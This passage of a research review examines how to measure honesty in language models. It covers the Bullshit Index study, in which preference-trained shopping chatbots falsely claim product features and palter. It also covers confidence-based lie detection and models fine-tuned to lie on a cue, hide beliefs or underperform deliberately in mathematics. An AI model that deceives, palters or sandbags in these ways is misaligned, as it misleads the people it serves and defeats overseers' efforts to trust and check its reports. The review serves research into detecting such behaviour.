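| Negative | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the three microwaves on sale had one, and the list didn't specify whether the third, which was the cheapest, did. Before preference training, the chatbot said this wasn't clear. Afterwards, it said all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

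Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Its rate of positive claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent and from 22.3% to 79.1% when it was unknown. On the original 1,200 scenarios, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

In the negative condition, the feature is listed as absent, so claiming that it is present looks like a lie. In the unknown condition, the list doesn't specify whether the feature is present. The claim may be true, but the chatbot has no grounds for it, which is closer to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 in the unknown condition and 16 in the negative one.

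### Did the model lose track of the truth?

Liang and colleagues conclude that training left the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, and mostly not confused about it. After training, its claims depended much less on the list. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Confusion could cause the same fall, so this alone doesn't support their conclusion. Their better evidence is that the trained model asserted features much more often even when its measured belief was low. If training had convinced the model that every product was excellent, those low readings would have disappeared.

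The readings come from the trained model, and preference training can distort its probabilities. Adding the same amount to every belief, or multiplying them all by the same factor, leaves the correlation unchanged, but pushing beliefs towards 0 and 1 changes it. If the overclaimer's six beliefs became 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the index would rise from 0.42 to 0.55 even though the speaker's claims stayed the same.

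Noise in the measured beliefs would also raise the index. Suppose the correlation between a model's claims and its real beliefs is 0.8 both before and after training. If half the variation in the measured beliefs after training is random noise, the measured correlation falls to 0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.57, and the index rises from 0.20 to 0.43. The model's claims would seem to follow its beliefs less closely than before, even though only the measurement had got worse.

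Liang and colleagues don't say whether the model answered the belief question before or after replying to the customer. If it answered afterwards, its tendency to favour its own claims could have raised the belief readings and hidden some of the insincerity.

The most direct check would compare the belief readings with the product list. If the readings separated present features from absent ones as well after training as before, the model clearly hadn't lost track of which features were present. Liang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but there is other evidence on both sides.

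In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after ordinary tuning. The "truthfulness direction", a pattern in the network's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, was highly similar in the two versions. Tuning also barely changed where the network stored facts. This makes it less likely that the shopping assistants forgot what was true, although Du and colleagues didn't study models rewarded for pleasing customers. A model could also keep this internal pattern but answer the belief question badly.

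The results in *RLHS* are less reassuring. After training on shopping alone, Llama-3-8B got worse at judging whether a text contained made-up information. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 50% on answers to questions and from 58% to 51% on summaries, where chance is 50%. These tests involved no customer to please. But the model was not much better than chance even before the training, and it may just have become more inclined to give one of the two answers.

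The chatbot's denials suggest that it could still read the list after training. With equal numbers of positive, negative and unknown cases, about 75% of the features it called absent before training were absent according to the list, compared with about 79% afterwards, though it denied features much less often. The share of its positive claims that were correct fell from about 73% to 39%.

### A lower bar for saying yes

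These figures are what we might expect if the model still weighed the evidence but needed much less of it before saying yes. A simple calculation can test this idea. Assume that the strength of the model's evidence for a feature follows a bell curve in each of the three conditions, with the same spread, and that the model claims the feature whenever the evidence passes a fixed bar. The figures from before training determine how far apart the curves are. We can then lower the bar until the model claims 67.9% of absent features, as it did after training, and see what the curves predict for the other two conditions:

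| Model and condition | Predicted positive claims | Actual positive claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unknown | 80% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, positive | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, unknown | 75% | 79.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, positive | 98.5% | 94.5% |

Lowering the threshold for answering yes reproduces most of the change. This doesn't rule out some loss of knowledge, because when nearly every answer is yes, a gap of two or four percentage points can hide a real decline in the ability to tell the conditions apart. Still, the calculation supports Liang and colleagues' view that the models didn't become very confused.

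It fits less well with their other conclusion, that the models became largely indifferent to the truth. If a salesperson says yes unless he is nearly certain the answer is no, his answer still depends on what he believes. When he says yes to something he thinks is probably false, he meets Marsili's condition for lying.

The index can't separate this behaviour from indifference, because it rises when claims become one-sided. Suppose beliefs follow a bell curve and a speaker always says yes above some cut-off and no below it. If a share q of the answers are yes, then

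r = φ(z) / √(q(1 − q)),

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. With half the answers yes, r is 0.399 / 0.5 ≈ 0.80, so the index is about 0.20. With 90% yes, r is 0.1755 / 0.3 ≈ 0.58, and the index is about 0.42. Both speakers follow their beliefs without exception.

Llama-3-8B's share of positive claims rose from about 40% to 83% across the three conditions. For a speaker who always followed a cut-off, that change would raise the index from 0.21 to 0.33, which is about two fifths of the reported increase. This is only an illustration, not a new estimate of the result. It assumes that beliefs follow a bell curve, which they can't do exactly because they lie between 0 and 1. The reported increase also comes from the original scenarios, where the shares may have been different.

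How uncertain answers were handled could also matter. The index allows only yes or no, but about a third of Llama-3-8B's replies counted as uncertain before training, compared with 6% afterwards. Liang and colleagues don't say whether they left these replies out or counted them as denials. Either choice would affect the index before training much more than the index after it.

AUROC would avoid the problem of one-sided claims. It would measure the probability that a speaker believes a randomly chosen statement they assert more strongly than a randomly chosen one they deny. In the example with six televisions, the sincere speaker and the overclaimer both get 1, the liar gets 0 and the indifferent speaker gets 0.5. Researchers could separately report how little belief a speaker needed to assert a statement. But neither AUROC nor the Bullshit Index works for a model that says yes to everything,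 because there are no denials to compare, and such a model might be the most indifferent of all.

### Later uses and rival accounts

Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two OpenAI models in a wider range of roles, such as a financial adviser selling a risky fund. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which seems to show almost complete indifference to the truth. (The paper prints the correlation for GPT-4o-mini as −0.48, but an index of 0.952 requires −0.048.) Asking the models to reason first, or telling them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, made no significant difference.

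These scores are hard to interpret. Every scenario in this test had a real drawback, and the test recorded the assistant's claim as whether it disclosed that drawback. A model that understood the scenarios would believe nearly all the drawbacks were real, so its claims would have little variation in belief to follow. A perfectly honest assistant would disclose every drawback and have no index. Leaving out a drawback isn't the same as denying it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that scores so close to 1 may have hidden the effects of the different prompts.

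A good way to validate the index would be to test it on a speaker known to be indifferent to the truth, but such a speaker is hard to create. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, told three models to play a bullshitter who answers without regard for the truth. On questions with four options, indifferent answers should be right about 25% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was right 76.1% of the time, Qwen 3.5 9B 41.2% and Gemma 4 only 11.9%. GPT-OSS mostly gave the true answer, while Gemma avoided it more often than chance would explain. These models could nearly always answer correctly when told to be truthful, so their answers in the bullshitter role still depended on what they knew.

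Other writers have mostly debated whether Frankfurt's idea applies to language models. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites the index as evidence that RLHF makes bullshit worse. *The Polite Liar* (2025) says the indifference to truth lies in the training, and argues that any system whose reward ignores truth is bullshitting. By that definition, the shopping assistants would count as bullshitters regardless of their index scores. But a reward that ignores truth can still teach a model to lie selectively, in which case the model's claims would depend closely on its beliefs.

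*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) attributes a model's false claims to the lack of a route by which facts could shape or correct its output, rather than to its attitude to truth. This may explain many ordinary hallucinations, but not the negative condition, where the prompt contained the fact and, before training, the model usually reported it or at least expressed doubt.

In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes dropping indifference and judging models by the quality of what they write. This approach avoids the difficulty of measuring belief, but it no longer distinguishes a lie from an honest error.

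### Single statements and misleading truths

Because the index is a correlation over many statements, it can't show whether a particular claim, such as the assistant's assertion about the quick-start button, was a lie. Grading a single claim requires a score for each statement, such as 1 − b or the margin. The belief question that Liang and colleagues used already provides b. The average of 1 − b over a model's assertions would still be meaningful if the model said yes to everything.

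The index also misses paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained chatbot recommended the cheapest one as an option that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the list of vacuums didn't specify its filter. A reader could fairly classify this claim as uncertain, which matches what the chatbot knew.

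Liang and colleagues estimated how much paltering harmed customers. They scored the outcome −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and 1 if the customer bought the cheapest suitable product. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before preference training and 0.89 points afterwards. The loss after training was larger than for any of the other three kinds of misleading language they studied, including unverified claims.

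## Tests of confidence signals on deliberate falsehoods

Researchers have tested whether b, a model's credence in its own claim, is low when the model lies. They compared confidence readings on answers labelled deceptive with readings on other answers. The results depend on how they chose the labels as well as on the readings.

### When outputs and internal activity disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), an early study, examined whether a mismatch between a model's output and what its internal activity indicates is a sign of lying. It compared the probabilities that two small base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to answers with the estimates of a probe trained on their internal activity. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.70 to "yes" as the answer to whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being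 right.

They sorted such disagreements by how confident each side was:

- **Confabulation:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe have different strengths, so that one is confidently right on questions where the other is unsure.

Confident contradictions between probes and outputs were rare on yes-or-no questions from web searches and on science questions. The probes were somewhat more accurate than the outputs, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Averaging the two sets of probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the outputs contained some knowledge that the probe missed.

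"Deception" was common only on a set of true and false statements about everyday facts. The models' outputs were at chance on these, with 50–51% correct, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result. They put "deception" in quotation marks because a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for believing one thing and choosing to say another. The experiment gave the models no reason to mislead anyone.

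### Belief and commitment

"Confidence" can mean how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true, or how firmly the speaker stands behind it. The two usually match in a sincere speaker, but a liar can firmly defend a claim while thinking it false. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about each separately in *Confidently Deceptive*.

In the same reply as its answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct (belief, b) and how confidently it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). It chose each rating from ten phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The insincerity score is 1 − b.

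The main models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They answered questions from three benchmarks:

- **ThoughtCrime:** 100 choices between an ethical and an unethical option.
- **DeceptionBench:** 300 scenarios with a motive to mislead, such as selling counterfeit fashion.
- **MASK:** 334 items that put pressure on the model over a known fact or ask it for disinformation.

Each model answered under five instructions. One was neutral and another asked for a persuasive answer. The other three asked for a factually incorrect answer, either stated plainly, made to look honest, or made to look honest and delivered with maximum certainty.

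Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It was instructed to flag the answer if it found evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead, but not for ordinary mistakes. In a sample, people agreed with 94% of its flags, and it caught 89% of the answers they considered deceptive. Three other models given the same instructions agreed with it on 70–82% of answers.

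Under the neutral instruction, GPT-5-Nano flagged between 22% and 57% of Qwen's and GLM's answers on DeceptionBench and MASK. These are the average ratings:

| Model and benchmark | Flagged answers: belief / commitment | Other answers: belief / commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.26 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
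| GLM, MASK | 0.26 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.64 |

Commitment was higher than belief in every flagged group and lower than belief in every other group. Flagged answers differed from the others mostly in belief, which was 0.22 to 0.49 lower, while commitment was 0.02 to 0.18 lower.

When models were told to give a falsehood, average belief in the flagged answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model and benchmark. Demanding maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment on ThoughtCrime from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed near the bottom of the scale. This is encouraging because the model was also told to report the highest confidence it could justify.

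The pattern was less clear in other models. DeepSeek-R1 showed it strongly on MASK but only slightly on DeceptionBench. GPT-OSS rarely gave deceptive answers unless asked for a falsehood. Its average belief in those few deceptive answers was 0.67 to 0.78, so a score based on belief would have rated many of them as fairly sincere.

The belief question also probably did not measure credence on every benchmark. In the counterfeit scenario, Qwen recommended describing the item's look without naming a brand, then rated this answer "almost certainly incorrect". A recommendation isn't true or false, so the rating probably meant that it was wrong in some other sense. The same problem affects ThoughtCrime, where the reference answer is the ethical option. MASK is mostly about facts, so its results are the best evidence on whether belief ratings reveal lies.

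### Asking again without the original instruction

A model told to give an incorrect answer may rate it "incorrect" just because of the instruction. To check for this, Asad and colleagues showed each model the question and the answer it had given in a new conversation, without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings, and asked it again what it believed.

For Qwen and GLM under the neutral instruction, average belief in the new conversation was still lower for flagged answers (0.16 to 0.56) than for others (0.77 to 0.81). The gap was widest for Qwen on MASK, at 0.16 against 0.77. On DeceptionBench and MASK, belief in falsehoods the models had given on request usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

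The instruction did affect some ratings. When Qwen was asked for a falsehood and GPT-5-Nano didn't flag the answer, average belief was 0.06 to 0.57 in the original conversation and 0.47 to 0.94 in the new one. A low rating in the original conversation can therefore reflect the instruction rather than the model's confidence in the answer, which is a good reason to ask again in a new conversation.

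### Belief against the other signals

Asad and colleagues then measured how well each signal ranked flagged answers above the others, using only the two instructions that didn't ask for a falsehood. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal of deception | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
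| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Stated belief did best in every column, and subtracting it from commitment gave a less useful signal than stated belief alone. If a question about a model's confidence doesn't specify which kind is meant, the answer may be something closer to commitment, which is a weaker signal.

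The comparison somewhat favors stated belief over the other measures. The models stated their belief after reasoning about the question, but gave P(True) in a new conversation with reasoning switched off. The average token probability covered the whole reply, including the reasoning and the ratings, so it is a poor measure of the probability the model assigned to the answer itself. For GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, token probability did better than belief (0.754 against 0.600), though only about 30 answers were flagged.

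The highest AUROC for stated belief, 0.99, comes from combining all five instructions. On ThoughtCrime, most answers were deceptive when the instruction asked for a falsehood, and hardly any were otherwise, so a signal that only detected which instruction the model had received would also score very well.

Token probability can be higher for a deliberate falsehood than for the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a quiz in which the model earns a point for each false answer and nothing for a true one. The model is asked whether 11 is prime after many rounds in which false answers were rewarded. In every example in this test set, the false answer had a higher likelihood than the true one. A score that took b from the token probabilities in that conversation would therefore always treat the lie as the more sincere answer. The reward again changes the answer probabilities,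 but here it does so through the prompt, without training.

### Fine-tuning that raised commitment but not belief

Asad and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 ThoughtCrime scenarios, each paired with its unethical option. This was supervised training on example answers, with no raters or reward model, although they call it "preference fine-tuning". The examples contained no requests for the model to deceive or to rate its confidence.

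Under the neutral instruction, average commitment rose by 0.098 on DeceptionBench and 0.106 on MASK, neither of which was in the training data. Average belief changed by 0.002 or less. Among DeceptionBench questions that both versions answered deceptively, the share of answers in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40%.

These belief averages combine honest and deceptive answers, so an increase in one group could have cancelled a decrease in the other. The separate figures suggest that the signal remained after fine-tuning. On DeceptionBench, average belief was 0.36 in the original model's flagged answers and 0.21 in the fine-tuned model's, although the two sets of answers came from partly different questions.

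The fine-tuned model could also still recognise deception. In DeceptionBench trials, each model was shown one honest and one deceptive answer of its own and asked which it would be more likely to give. The original model picked the deceptive answer in 31% of trials and the fine-tuned model in 74%. But when shown the deceptive answers alone, the original model labelled 95% of them deceptive and the fine-tuned model 99%.

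People compared deceptive answers from the two versions without seeing the ratings, and in 37 of 47 comparisons they found the answer with higher commitment more likely to influence them. The answers also differed in content and wording, so commitment may not have been the cause. If raters do prefer answers with higher commitment, preference training could reward commitment while belief stays low. The model would then be more persuasive, but asking it directly whether its answer is true would still reveal the lie.

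This experiment doesn't show that belief ratings stay the same after training that rewards factual falsehoods, because a model can choose the unethical option in a dilemma without changing its beliefs about facts.

### False answers on a cue

Training on false answers gave a much worse result. Liars' Bench, a public collection of tests for lie detectors, includes models trained to answer yes-or-no factual questions wrongly when the user's message contains an irrelevant cue (a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp).

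Asad and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and cue. They kept the six in which the model answered correctly at least 90% of the time without the cue and at most 60% of the time with it, and usually reported its confidence in the required format. These six produced 877 false answers with usable confidence ratings.

Two models rated their false answers almost as likely to be true as their correct ones. When a woman's name was the cue to answer falsely, Qwen2.5-72B's average belief in its false answers was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the correct answers it gave without the cue. Gemma 3 27B's belief in its false answers was 0.84. For Qwen, belief, commitment and token probability were all close to chance at separating false answers from true ones.

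In the other four combinations, average belief in the false answers was 0.45 to 0.60, but 28% to 48% of the false answers had a belief rating of 0.85 or more. Low belief still separated false from correct answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85. In one of the four combinations, token probability reached an AUROC of 0.98.

Whether the Qwen model lied depends on what the training changed. Asad and colleagues think it behaved as though it believed the falsehoods, noting that the reasoning in these experiments usually treated the false answer as correct. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that such training may teach a model that the cue changes which answer is right. In either case, the model would be answering sincerely.

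The answer might also be a reflex with no belief behind it. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that has learned to whine at the door to get into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe. The model could then have given a high belief rating because it tends to favour whatever it has just written. Alternatively, the model could have lied about both the fact and its belief, but this seems less likely because its training task required only true-or-false answers.

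These answers don't fit the description of honest errors well either, because the same model answers 97% of such questions correctly without the cue. As with the mistake about the publisher of *Harry Potter*, the insincerity score, 1 − b, depends on the context in which the researcher asks. It averages 0.13 in the conversation with the cue but would be close to 1 on a neutral query without it. A flagrant lie and a belief that changes with the cue would both produce a score close to 1 on the neutral query.

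Further questions could help separate these explanations. If the cue changes what the model believes, its answers to related questions should change to match while the cue is present. If the cue triggers only a reflex, the model might answer the original question wrongly but still use the right fact in a calculation or translation.

### Models shown to believe otherwise

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that much of the research on lie detection is open to doubt about whether the model believes what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. If it has come to believe the claim, a detector that does not flag it is correct, but the test will count this as a failure.

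Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Self-reports could also mislead, because Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these models, falsely reported hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of questions even before it was trained to deceive. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

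Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, and deny doing so. The researchers wrote an instruction describing each behaviour, collected the base model's reasoning and answers under it, used another model to tidy these up, and then trained the base model on them without the instruction.

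As one check for belief, the researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. In one example they kept, the reasoning includes "I do know the user is female", but the answer denies any knowledge of the user's gender.

The models had trained on reasoning of this kind, so they might only have been repeating it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief would matter but the question didn't mention it. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, the model with the belief that the user is a woman used the feminine form, "contente". On tasks like this, the Qwen 3.5 models relied on the intended gender 60% of the time, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new problems, the models that underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so.

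Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie about trivia. One uses answer probabilities. After the model makes a statement, it gets 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier checks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for a pattern that tends to follow a lie. Two others probe the model's internal activity. The last is a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning and answer.

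Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance. For the classifier on answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50 on trained lies, and AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The paper's figures for the two base models on prompted lies are lower, at 0.76 and 0.80, but the drop is still large. The probes' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

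When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide its knowledge of the user's gender, the classifier's balanced accuracy was still only 0.51, so training doesn't seem to explain the classifier's failure. The classifier had learned from lies about science questions, and what it learned seems not to carry over to denials of hidden knowledge. But one of the probes, which read the model's activity as the model answered "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause that probe's decline.

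The classifier doesn't measure credence in the disputed claim, so its failure is little evidence about b. Stated belief performed well in Asad and colleagues' tests, but they didn't independently establish what their models believed. Neither study tested stated belief on models with verified beliefs, which would be the most informative test.

### Verifying belief to test a measure of belief

Such a test would face a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To find out whether a measure of belief works on lies, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and to know that they need another measure of belief. The examples are therefore limited to lies that at least one method can already detect, and these may be easier for other methods to detect.

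Cooney and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning revealed what the lying model believed. This selection most directly benefits the language model that reads the reasoning, and they regard that model's score of 0.82 as partly a result of it.

The results of Asad and colleagues have a similar weakness. The researchers had GPT-5-Nano check each model's reasoning for evidence that the model knew it was misleading someone. A model that has just written that its answer is false only has to repeat this when it rates its belief. In one example, GPT-OSS wrote a blog post claiming that birds are government drones. The reasoning that GPT-5-Nano read included both "It's obviously false" and the belief rating GPT-OSS was about to give, because the researchers had removed ratings only from the final answer.

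Smith and colleagues point out that labels based on a model's reasoning treat any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention as honest. A test that uses these labels therefore can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of talk about deception. The researchers expect this to matter more if future models learn to keep deceptive thoughts out of their reasoning.

Asking again in a new conversation partly solves this, because the model no longer sees its own reasoning. Qwen's average belief in its flagged MASK answers was still only 0.16. But GPT-5-Nano flagged those answers partly based on the reasoning, so the result may not apply to lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

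Every method of labelling is somewhat circular, but this is less of a problem when the label and the measure rely on different kinds of evidence. For testing a stated probability, the French translations are better than reasoning because the model never has to describe its belief. Another option is to supply the fact in the prompt, as with the product lists given to the shopping assistants. Cooney and colleagues think this will probably work for facts a model finds plausible, but less reliably for implausible ones, which the model may not accept.

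### Lies against honest errors

Most of these experiments compare lies with truthful answers. For their trivia test, Cooney and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly, which excluded honest errors about the facts. Asad and colleagues grouped honest errors with truthful answers and didn't report separate results for them.

A good result on such a test may therefore be little evidence that belief ratings can distinguish a lie from a mistake. Suppose that 90% of the answers in the comparison group are truthful and have higher belief ratings than any of the lies. The other 10% are honest guesses whose ratings have the same distribution as those of the lies. AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, even though the ratings distinguish the lies from the guesses no better than chance.

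Guesses could easily look like this, since a made-up birthday and a deliberately false one can both have a very low b. The margin r − b would separate them, but Asad and colleagues didn't ask about rival answers. Settled misconceptions should be easier to tell from lies, because a model should report high belief in a misconception it holds. Results from the models trained to respond to a cue suggest that this happens, if their false answers were sincere.

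*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison between lies and honest errors. It tests detectors on lies told by four open-weight models, including false denials of knowledge, which it compares with honest denials in the same words. A detector based on a pattern of internal activity linked to knowledge separated the false denials from the honest ones on two models and narrowly on a third. But on the wider set of lies, when the researchers set the cut-offs to flag only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. An honest "I don't know" is a true statement, so comparing it with a false denial doesn't test whether a detector can tell lies from honest errors.

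Researchers could use MASK to compare lies with honest errors made under the same kind of pressure. Many of the false claims in its "no belief" cases are probably guesses rather than lies, so they could be compared with the false claims that contradict a consistent belief.
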